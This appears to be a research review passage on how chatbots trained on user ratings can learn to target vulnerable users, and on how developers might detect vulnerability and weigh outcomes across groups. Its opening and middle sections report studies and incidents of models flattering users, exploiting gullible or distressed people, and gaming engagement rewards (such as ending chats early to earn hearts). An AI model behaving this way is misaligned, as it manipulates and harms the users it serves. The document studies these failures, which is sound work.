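A real user's profile rarely identifies the person as gullible. Williams and colleagues ran further experiments with less obvious clues, using a population in which half of the users were exploitable. When they removed the profile and left only subtle hints in the user's message, the chatbot struggled to tell exploitable users from the others in a single exchange but could do it over two. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, so that the chatbot had to rely on what they said next, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

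In one version, profiles associated exploitable users with the color red and other users with blue. The chatbot learned to use color faster than it had learned to use gullibility. Deleting sensitive traits from profiles may therefore protect users poorly, because the chatbot can instead use any other detail that predicts ratings.

Weak clues are much less useful, however, when exploitable users are a small minority. If exploitable users reward validation exactly as strongly as other users punish it, validating everyone who shows a certain clue increases total reward only if more than half of those people are exploitable. When half of all users are exploitable, the clue only has to be more common among them than among the others, but when 2% are, it has to be more than 49 times as common. At 2%, if 75% of exploitable users and 20% of others showed a clue, only about 7% of the people showing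 it would be exploitable. The 2% result therefore depends on a strong clue, though a long chat history might well supply one.

The experiments have other limits that are harder to work around. Harmful behavior emerged in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2 models, but these are all small, with at most 27 billion parameters. No real people rated the replies. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, whereas in human conversations the chatbots were more sycophantic than the people. Simulated users may therefore be too easy to please. Williams and colleagues respond that their argument requires only a few real users to reward harmful replies. Their response is a fair defense of the claim that targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

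### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the update's release, the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested the model's behavior. These evaluations run on fixed sets of test prompts. In a trial comparing the old and new versions, the small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. The company judged that trial by aggregate figures such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

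Some expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not explicitly told testers to look for it, and none of its release tests tracked it. Faced with encouraging numbers and a few people's negative impressions, the company chose to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

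The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, so training on user ratings is a likely but unproven contributor.

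This case shows aggregate metrics failing, not a model singling out vulnerable users. OpenAI described a general change in the model's behavior and published no results for different kinds of user. The same flattery may have hurt some people more than others because they were more susceptible to it.

A model that flattered only the exploitable 2% of users would have been harder to catch than OpenAI's April update. Expert testers would have noticed the flattery only if they happened to write like those users, and the trial would have shown a higher thumbs-up rate. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over qualitative warnings even when the metrics looked good. Those are sensible responses to the April failure, but the therapy chatbot passed two standard sycophancy tests.

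OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* observes that a single default can't suit all 500 million weekly users' preferences. Ratings could help a developer adapt a model to each user, but they would also reward the model for finding users who like harmful replies.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up with a larger model and real feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a separate model to predict hearts, then added its predictions to the rewards for helpfulness and safety.

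In a live trial, the model version trained most strongly to earn hearts from users received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. Because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, the model learned to say goodbye too soon. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

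Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Lonely users may be especially common in these conversations, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model treated them differently or whether anyone came to harm.

Because hearts are so rare, a small group of users could also have a disproportionate influence on training. If 2% of users left hearts ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply 17% of all hearts, and their preferences could change the replies that other people receive. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates an extreme version, in which a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users teaches a model false information that it then gives to everyone.

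*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later work training social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The team now uses predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. They measured success by engagement, so their results don't show whether the chatbots were good for the people who used them most.

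*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also trained models to win more engagement from simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5%, but disinformation increased by 188.6%. These are again overall figures, so they don't show who received the worst content.

None of these studies tested whether training on real ratings leads a large model to target a small minority of users. A company with enough data could test this by identifying users who often give a thumbs-up to replies that a context-aware judge considers harmful. It could then compare how the chatbot treats them before and after training on ratings, using other users as a comparison group.

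### Unequal treatment without user ratings

If such a test found that vulnerable users were receiving worse replies, either user ratings or training for a warmer tone could be the cause. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer. They used no user ratings and did not reward the models for telling people apart. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

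Training on replies rewritten in a cold style did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the warmth was probably responsible. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests changed little, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who made a chatbot friendlier for everyone could therefore give sad users the least accurate answers without noticing.

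*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people don't simply reward flattery. In three large sets of human judgments about pairs of replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often because the user was right.

When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, raters favored the less agreeable reply by 2 points. The preference for validation was stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model could exploit this kind of variation, since the replies that win approval differ between users.

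Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested 14 models with messages that called for some disagreement. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The researchers didn't trace this difference to training on ratings, and the wording of the messages may explain some of it. But the results do show that many models already give worse replies to people who don't want to be corrected.

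Models can also exploit users' vulnerability because a company tells them to pursue a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden business goals, and 12 of the models used a customer's distress or financial trouble to push those goals. The instructions caused this behavior, but the result suggests that many models can already recognize the kinds of vulnerability that training on ratings might teach them to exploit.

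## Adapting a model to each user's vulnerability

If a chatbot's usual reply helps most people and harms a few, a developer could try to give those few a different reply. That takes information about the user, and a system that relies on more information can go wrong in more ways.

### From one default to a lasting profile

Giving every user the same cautious default requires no information about who is vulnerable. For example, a chatbot could acknowledge any worried user's feelings without endorsing their beliefs. This protects vulnerable people whom a detector would miss, and it works well if the cautious reply is about as good for everyone else. If it isn't, the majority gets worse replies. In the earlier example of the chatbot update, keeping the old version for everyone would spare the susceptible 2% of users a 40-point drop in good outcomes but deny everyone else a 2-point gain.

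A developer can also let people choose their own settings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes quiet hours, which parents can set on linked accounts, and study hours, when ChatGPT guides a student through a problem by default. Settings are easy to understand and undo, but they help only people who recognize a problem and want to solve it. Someone in treatment for OCD might choose a setting that stops a chatbot from answering the same question about the front door twice. Someone in early psychosis who believes the neighbors are sending signals has no reason to choose a more skeptical chatbot. The person with OCD will also most want to switch the setting off when it matters, so a delay before changes take effect might help.

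A chatbot that asks a question before giving advice collects a little more information about the user. When child-safety experts disagreed about whether a chatbot should tell a child to talk to his or her mother, the missing fact was what the mother was like. The chatbot could ask how she usually reacts, and it wouldn't need to store the answer. But questions slow everyone down, and people don't always mention what matters. A developer could limit questions to topics where the answer would change the advice.

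A chatbot can also react to signs within a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance. In ChatGPT's teen version, reminders redirect students who seem to be taking shortcuts with homework, and parents with linked accounts receive notifications in some high-risk situations. Reacting to signs within a conversation requires no record of earlier chats, which is good for privacy but limits what the system can detect. For example, if a user asks about the front door for the fourth time but does so in a new conversation, the system can't detect the repetition.

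The most demanding option is lasting inference, in which a system estimates something about a person from stored memory or their behavior and applies it to later conversations. This can detect patterns that develop over weeks, but its mistakes also last longer.

### A detector that is usually wrong

Suppose that 20,000 of a million users are susceptible, and that a detector flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other users. It would flag 18,000 susceptible users and 49,000 others, so only 27% of the people it flags would be susceptible.

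Such a detector can still be useful if acting on a false alarm does little harm. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps flagged users on the old version and gives everyone else the update.

| Who gets the update | Average effect | Good outcomes lost among susceptible users, per million users | Other users who miss the benefit, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1.16 points | 8,000 | 0 |
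| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 980,000 |
| Everyone except flagged users | +1.78 points | 800 | 49,000 |
| Everyone except susceptible users (a perfect detector) | +1.96 points | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the update from flagged users cuts the expected loss among susceptible users by 90% and raises the average effect. Each flagged person has a 27% chance of avoiding a 40-point loss and a 73% chance of missing a 2-point gain, so withholding gains an average of about 9.3 points per flagged person. It would still help on average even if only one flagged person in 20 were susceptible.

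The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the update harmed susceptible users by 5 points instead of 40, withholding it from flagged users would yield 1.85 points on average, slightly less than the 1.86 from giving it to everyone.

OpenAI estimates that only 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same error rates and 800 million users, a detector would correctly flag about 500,000 people and wrongly flag 40 million, so only about one flag in 80 would be right. Withholding the update from flagged users would then lower the average effect, even if the update turned every good outcome in the susceptible group into a bad one. A developer might still withhold it, because a psychotic episode and a mildly disappointing month count as equal losses in this average.

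The calculation also assumes that flagged users keep the old version. If they instead got a much more restrictive chatbot that left each of them worse off by more than 9.3 points, the benefit would disappear.

A developer can't directly observe which users are susceptible, but a trial among flagged users would help check the detector. If the detector works as described, randomly giving half of them the update should lower good outcomes in that half by about 9.3 points. About 450 flagged users would give an 80% chance of detecting such a drop, compared with the 20,000 randomly chosen people needed to detect the average gain.

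### Predicting who is under 18

ChatGPT's age prediction is the best-documented current example of lasting inference. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, and their stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teen protections. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system can also use the general topics a person discusses, and that a new prediction can override a stated date of birth.

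OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder reports that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If both figures are right, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults, although OpenAI may have improved it since.

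TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, adults being put in teen mode, but it isn't clear how common this is. If the system correctly flagged 88 million minors and wrongly flagged 5% of 700 million adults, 35 million adults would get teen protections, and 72% of flags would be right. That is far better than 27%, mainly because minors would be one in eight users instead of one in 50.

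Age is also unusually easy to verify. An adult in teen mode can ask for a check and, depending on the country, submit a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Users have no similar way to prove that they aren't prone to psychosis. Appeals mostly correct cases where the system takes an adult for a teenager, since a 15-year-old whom it takes for an adult has little reason to complain.

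Correctly identifying a teenager doesn't guarantee the protections work. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that some guardrails worked, but that parents received no alerts even after testers posing as teenagers had talked for an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that ChatGPT failed in five key areas of the group's tests. In a separate study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, parental alerts also did not consistently identify risky conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

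We can't tell from these tests how often the system misses a real teenager in crisis, but the cases it missed were not subtle. Better age prediction wouldn't have helped, because the testers' accounts were already linked to a parent. OpenAI could make the alerts more sensitive, which would also produce more false alarms. For most families a false alarm means an awkward conversation, but it could be dangerous for a teenager whose parent is part of the problem.

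### What a flag costs

The calculation for the chatbot update counted only one downside of a false alarm, the 2-point benefit that the person missed. In practice, flagging people has other downsides.

Inferring vulnerability usually means collecting sensitive information about everyone, including the great majority who aren't vulnerable. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". An inferred tendency toward psychosis or compulsion is far more sensitive than an age, and a leak could affect someone's job or insurance. The same profile could also help a model that had learned to exploit vulnerable users.

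Stigma is harder to measure. If a user once mentioned depression, the chatbot might answer an ordinary question about taxes by suggesting they see a doctor. That is patronizing, and if users learned that mentioning an illness led to worse service, fewer would mention it. The detector would then miss more of the people it was built to protect.

Vulnerability also comes and goes. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible in any month, but that it is a different 2% each time. Even with a perfect detector, permanent flags would cover 24% of users after a year, when only 2% would be susceptible. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of other users each month, independently of earlier months, then over a year it would flag 46% of never-susceptible users at least once.

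Flags should therefore expire unless new evidence supports them. The time limit should depend on the vulnerability, since a breakup may make someone vulnerable for a few weeks while OCD can last for decades. People should also be able to see and contest their flags, although someone in early psychosis might take a flag as evidence that others are watching. Having the model adapt within a single conversation avoids some of these problems because the adjustment can end when the conversation does.

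### Guardrails built around a profile

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that adapts to more than a user's age. The guardrail is a set of checks around a chatbot that can also take actions for its user. In the paper's example, over-the-counter painkillers may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners. One component reads the chat history and fills in a profile of the user's health, work, personality and mood. Another uses the profile and the current request to write safety rules for that user. Other components check the chatbot's plan and final reply against those rules.

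The test set contained about 2,900 requests for which the right decision depended on the user. PSG-Agent caught 62% of the requests that a chatbot should refuse, while four comparison systems caught between 15% and 25%. One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4o with the chat history but no structured profile, did no better than GPT-4o without the history. More context alone may therefore not make a model more careful.

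When PSG-Agent flagged a request for refusal, it was right 94% of the time, but that figure depends on the share of requests that call for refusal. The published results imply that this share was about 48% and that PSG-Agent wrongly flagged about 4% of the other requests. If the share were 2%, only about 25% of its flags would be right at the same error rates.

The profile was 89% accurate for health and psychological conditions but only 61% accurate for personality and emotional state. Wu and colleagues attribute the high figure to users who mention their medical history directly, but people rarely say that they are becoming psychotic or dependent on a chatbot. GPT-4o wrote the chat histories to reflect each profile, so real histories probably contain fewer clues.

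In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed the narrower problem of recommending films and games to people with particular sensitivities, such as a phobia of needles or a history of self-harm. They first trained models on examples that explained which titles to remove for a given user and why. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for relevant titles, safe titles and lists of the right length. The penalty was largest for unsafe titles near the top of a list.

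With one of the trained models, 1.2% of the top five film recommendations conflicted with the user's sensitivity, compared with 35.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had no such training. The trained model's recommendations were only slightly less relevant. Its top five included 7.7% of the films that people had recommended in the original conversations, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.2.

This result is good, but the problem is easier than emotional support. Parental guides and volunteers have already labeled thousands of films for violence and other triggers, but no such guide exists for a chatbot's replies. The researchers also inserted statements of the user's sensitivity into the test conversations, which gave the models a clear clue. Even the film labels were imperfect. Human raters checked 50 test cases and agreed in only 74% of them that the supposedly safe answers respected the user's sensitivity.

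Personal information can also make a chatbot less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which compares the same models with and without memories of a user. The memories were truthful and harmless, but they generally made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Guo and colleagues argue that a user's background can make a harmful request seem innocent. The effect varied in size between simulated users, and the researchers suggest that emotionally dependent users may be at greater risk. Reminding the models not to let personal details excuse an unsafe request reduced the problem considerably, though it made some models worse at personalization.

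PSG-Agent and PS-Bench are compatible because PSG-Agent turns a profile into explicit safety rules, while PS-Bench tests how a model behaves when it simply has memories available as it answers. A developer could apply both lessons by letting personal information make a chatbot more cautious but never less cautious. This would sometimes frustrate users, such as a nurse whose job gives them a good reason to ask about dangerous doses. With or without this rule, a developer who adds memory should rerun the ordinary safety tests with it switched on.

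### A chatbot partly made by its user

Most safety tests start with a chatbot that has no history with anyone. *The User-In-Context Framework* adapts Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of child development to explain why this matters. Bronfenbrenner argued that repeated interactions between children and their surroundings drive development. When a chatbot has memory, users change their own surroundings by talking to it.

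The framework describes several ways users and chatbots adapt to each other. Users state preferences directly through ratings and settings, and reveal them indirectly, for instance by dropping one topic and returning to another. They also learn which phrasings get the replies they want. Eventually the exchanges can settle into a routine, and any departure from it then feels significant. By the 500th conversation, both the user and the chatbot's behavior toward that user may have changed.

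A fresh chatbot might question a user's suspicions about the neighbors. After months of conversation, its memory might contain dozens of notes about the neighbors, the user's preference for supportive replies, and a record of the user ending conversations that turned skeptical. A tester who sent the same message to a fresh chatbot would learn little about the reply this user would get.

The framework also suggests that a new user might feel coldly dismissed by a challenge that a long-term user would accept as a useful reality check. If so, no single balance between agreement and challenge is right for every stage of use.

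The framework is conceptual and presents no new data, so it doesn't establish how much a typical chatbot changes over 500 conversations. A developer could measure this by sending the same message to three versions of the chatbot: one with no memory, one with a consenting user's memory, and one with an equally long memory from someone else. A difference between the last two would show that the user's particular history mattered, not just the length of the memory. Running the test on people with 10, 100 and 500 past conversations would show whether the difference grows. Because the test copies only the chatbot's memory, it wouldn't measure how the conversations had changed the user.

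If a system personalizes protection by inferring vulnerability from a user's conversations, and the chatbot has helped to shape those conversations, the system may be detecting the chatbot's own influence. A user who asks for reassurance ten times a day might have arrived with that habit or developed it because the chatbot always answered. In the second case, flagging the user would leave the cause in place, and the chatbot could create the same habit in others.

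### When to protect everyone

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made an influential case for protecting whole populations. In the 1980s he pointed out that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Many heart attacks, for example, occur in people with unremarkable cholesterol because there are so many of them. Treating only the people with the highest cholesterol would not prevent most of those heart attacks. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure with a large benefit for the population may offer very little to each participant.

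The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If 2% of users are susceptible, the other 98% account for more of the total harm unless susceptible users are at least 49 times as likely to be harmed. For example, if a behavior harms 10% of susceptible users and 0.5% of others, susceptible users face 20 times the risk, but among a million users it harms 2,000 susceptible people and 4,900 others.

Even if the detector described earlier triggered perfect protection for every flagged user, it would prevent only 2,045 of these 6,900 cases, or 30%. A universal safeguard that prevented a third of cases in both groups would do better, without collecting any information about users. If the risk to other users were only 0.1%, there would be 980 cases among them, and the detector would prevent 62% of the total. A universal safeguard would then have to prevent more than 62% of cases to do better.

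Some harms from chatbots probably fit Rose's argument. In the experiment that trained models to sound warmer, errors rose only 1.6 times as much as usual when the user expressed sadness, far below 49 times. If 2% of messages expressed sadness, they would contain about 3% of the extra errors. Fixing the problem only for sad users would leave nearly all the extra errors, so it makes more sense to improve the model's accuracy for everyone.

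Rose's argument is weaker for severe and rare outcomes. The risk that a chatbot will reinforce a delusion may well be hundreds of times higher for someone in early psychosis than for most users, though nobody has measured it. Counting cases also ignores severity, and one hospitalization can do more harm than thousands of slightly worse decisions.

The argument for applying the same safeguard to everyone fails when a response that helps some users harms or inconveniences others. Refusing to confirm that a door is locked might help a person with OCD, but it would annoy or inconvenience almost everyone else who asked. A universal safeguard makes sense when most users lose little from it, as when a chatbot declines to endorse a suspicion it can't verify. When the safeguard would take away something most people benefit from, a developer has more reason to have the chatbot ask a question or respond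 to signs in the conversation, and to keep a lasting profile of the user only if those fail.

Even simple universal safeguards can run into Rose's paradox. ChatGPT's break reminders may do almost nothing for most teenagers who see them, so many will probably learn to dismiss them. The teenagers who most need a break may learn to do so fastest. Developers should therefore measure whether a safeguard still changes behavior after someone has seen it a hundred times, and report the result separately for the heaviest users.

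## Whose outcomes a model should be optimized for

A developer who can't identify susceptible users may have to choose one version of a chatbot for everyone. In the earlier example, an update raises the rate of good outcomes from 90% to 92% for 98% of users but lowers it from 90% to 50% for the susceptible 2%. The developer needs a moral rule to decide whether to release the update, and the obvious rules lead to different decisions.

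| Rule | What it looks at | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average | 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 40 = +1.16 points | Release |
| Protect the worst-off group | The lowest rate in any group falls from 90% to 50% | Reject |
| Count susceptible users' losses w times | 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 40 × w | Reject if w is above 2.45 |
| Let no group lose more than 5 points | Susceptible users lose 40 | Reject, whatever the benefits |

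The break-even weight of 2.45 is the majority's total gain (1.96) divided by the minority's total loss (0.8). A developer might choose a higher weight simply because bad outcomes are more severe for susceptible users. If losing a good outcome means a relapse for them and a mildly disappointing month for anyone else, most people would probably count the relapse as far more than 2.45 times as bad. The philosophical dispute matters most when the outcomes are equally bad for both groups.

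### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the average. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he asks us to choose between two societies as if we had the same chance of being each person in them. A rational person would then pick the society with the higher average utility, where utility measures how much outcomes matter to the people who experience them. Under the update, that person would have a 98% chance of gaining 2 points and a 2% chance of losing 40, which is a good bet if every point matters equally. If a susceptible user's points mattered more than 2.45 times as much as another user's, the update would fail Harsanyi's own rule.

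The main objection is that users are separate people. Someone who gambles for themselves accepts the risk of loss for a chance to win, but the update benefits some users and harms others. The philosopher John Rawls made this complaint about utilitarianism in general. Harsanyi would answer that setting aside your own position is what makes a judgment moral.

The objection is weaker if nobody can tell who is susceptible, because every user then faces the same gamble and might reasonably accept it. A person who knows they have OCD faces a different gamble. Better detection of susceptible users therefore makes it harder to justify giving everyone the update, but it also gives the developer a way to avoid the harm.

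### Protecting the worst-off

Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their place in society, but he thought they should not assign probabilities without evidence to the places they might occupy. They would instead follow the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst possible result, and so would judge institutions by how well the least advantaged people do.

Harsanyi objects that maximin amounts to treating the worst result as nearly certain. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York because the flight might crash. In another of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. Harsanyi argues that Rawls's principle would give it to the patient who is also dying of cancer, and would live a few more months, instead of the one who would recover fully. A chatbot developer who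 followed the rule strictly would have to accept a change that helped severely depressed users very slightly, even if it made the chatbot almost useless to everyone else.

Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. His doubts about probabilities also carry less weight here, because a developer can estimate what share of users is susceptible. But a good estimate may not settle whose outcomes to optimize for. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagreed about moral ideals, and that Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality while Rawls's approach expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

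The rule's result also depends on whether the developer compares groups or individuals. Among a million users, 100,000 have a bad month with the old version and 88,400 with the new one. The worst-off individual has a bad month either way. Harsanyi notes that Rawls breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The first difference is at the 88,401st-worst-off person, who has a good month only with the update. A developer who applies the rule to individuals, and counts each month as either good or bad, would therefore choose the update. The developer would reject it only when comparing each group's chances of a bad month.

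Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* describes a more moderate view, in which benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but the worst-off don't have absolute priority. One way to apply this is to treat each group's chance of a good outcome, p, as its well-being, and add up a function of p that flattens as p rises, weighting each group by its size. With the logarithm, the majority's gain is 0.98 × ln(92/90) = 0.022 and the minority's loss is 0.02 × ln(90/50) = 0.012, so the update still passes. With a function that flattens much faster, such as −1/p², the loss slightly outweighs the gain and the update fails.

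Parfit's view doesn't determine how fast the function should flatten. It also gives priority to people who are badly off, who may not be the people a chatbot affects most. A lonely user who hardly responds to chatbots may have a stronger claim to help than a contented user who responds strongly.

### Many small gains against one serious loss

T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up gains and losses across people. His essay on contractualism in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams, proposes that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In his later book *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines a worker, Jones, who is trapped after an accident in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching,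 because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

The update looks like the same kind of case. Each susceptible user loses 40 points while every other user gains only 2, so a susceptible user has a stronger complaint against the new version than anyone in the majority has against the old one.

But the 2 points are a change in the chance of a good outcome. If each person's outcome is fixed in advance, at least 19,600 of the 980,000 other users gain a good outcome, while at least 8,000 susceptible users lose one. Those 19,600 people have as serious a complaint against the old version as the susceptible users have against the update. Scanlon allows numbers to decide between equally serious claims, so even his view might favor the update. It would reject the update if the harm to susceptible users were much more severe, or if we judged complaints by each person's chances beforehand.

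Critics of Scanlon's approach also point out that we routinely accept small risks of serious harm for modest benefits to many people. For example, cars kill some pedestrians, but few people think we should ban driving.

### A fixed limit on harm

A limit such as "no group may lose more than 5 points" has a practical advantage over giving extra weight to susceptible users' outcomes, because an auditor can check a published limit. A company that earns money from the satisfied majority has a reason to argue for a lower weight.

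Whether any group breaks a limit depends heavily on how finely the developer divides users. With many groups, chance alone can make one seem to break the limit, as with worst-group scores. Even with perfect data, nearly any real improvement will leave some group worse off if the groups are small enough.

A limit on losses also favors whichever version came first. If the limit were 1 point, a developer running the old version could not release the update, and a developer already running the update could not go back, because the majority would then lose 2 points.

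### What ordinary preference training optimizes

Developers rarely write down any of these rules. Many train a scoring model on pairs of replies in which a rater has picked the better one, then train the chatbot to get high scores. The scoring model usually receives no information about who the rater was.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data, this method ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. If A is the set of possible replies and p(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b, then

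BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b), summed over the replies b in A

When raters compare two replies, the result is a majority vote. If 98% of raters slightly prefer a reply that would badly hurt the other 2%, that reply wins, however severe the harm. With more replies, raters can express stronger feelings through their rankings. But if 98% of raters rank reply A one place above reply B, the other 2% can reverse the result only by ranking A more than 49 places below B, and few developers compare that many replies to one prompt.

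Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and a serious loss for students who can't otherwise afford college.

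The researchers also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average utility of each reply. A developer who trains on ratings therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether they are following Harsanyi. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a few users may badly want to hear that their delusions are true.

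They propose having the scoring model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for a reason missing from the data. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then gave it pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior. An ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. One version of the new model did so in 13% when it ranked replies by the bottom of their range, though it was slightly less accurate on helpfulness (66% against 68%). The missing information here was the raters' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of users.

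### Training for the worst-off group

Rawls's rule has a close technical counterpart in worst-group training, which minimizes the largest average error in any group:

minimize over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and L_g is its average error on group g. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains that groups with larger errors get more weight in the next training step. In the original work by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, this greatly improved accuracy for the worst-performing group but slightly lowered average accuracy. A later version by Ramesh and colleagues applies the idea to preference data and adjusts for group size so that small groups aren't disadvantaged.

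*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same principle to chatbots. The paper first showed how a single scoring model neglects a minority, using GPT-4 to play two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the scoring model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first group but fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

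Their method assigns each rater to whichever of two scoring models better explains that person's choices, retrains both models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each step of training, it adjusts the chatbot to better satisfy the group it currently serves worst. In one test, the resulting chatbot beat the original model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained the ordinary way on the ten-to-one mix beat the original 55% and 45% of the time.

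That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the method appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Ordinary training on an equal mix scored 56% and 52%, so nearly half of the second group's 15-point improvement may come from balanced data. Also, the smallest minority tested made up about 9% of raters, well above 2%.

Worst-group training also has a problem similar to the one Harsanyi raised against maximin. If even the best possible replies to people in early psychosis scored lower than ordinary replies to everyone else, training would keep focusing on that group long after the extra focus had stopped helping. A developer could instead measure how far each group's score falls below the best achievable for that group, but would have to estimate that best score.

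A more serious problem is that the raters may not be the people at risk. Some are paid to judge replies to other people's problems, and others are simulated. If users rate their own conversations instead, MaxMin-RLHF could treat users who like having their delusions validated as a neglected minority and train the chatbot to validate those delusions more. Protecting the worst-off group requires evidence of how its members are doing, such as their symptoms or sleep, as well as what they like.

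### Training for the lower tail

Developers who don't know the groups can optimize a lower-tail average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse training, which maximizes the average reward over the worst share α of replies instead of over all replies. This discourages replies that are obviously terrible, but not ones that look harmless to a judge who doesn't know the user.

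If a developer could apply the same calculation to effects on users, setting α would mean choosing between protecting the worst-off and maximizing the average. In the example, suppose everyone in a group has the same change in their chances. With α at 2%, the calculation includes only susceptible users, and the developer would reject the update. Raising α includes more people who gain, and above 42% the developer would accept the update. A developer who cared about the worst-affected third of users would still reject it.

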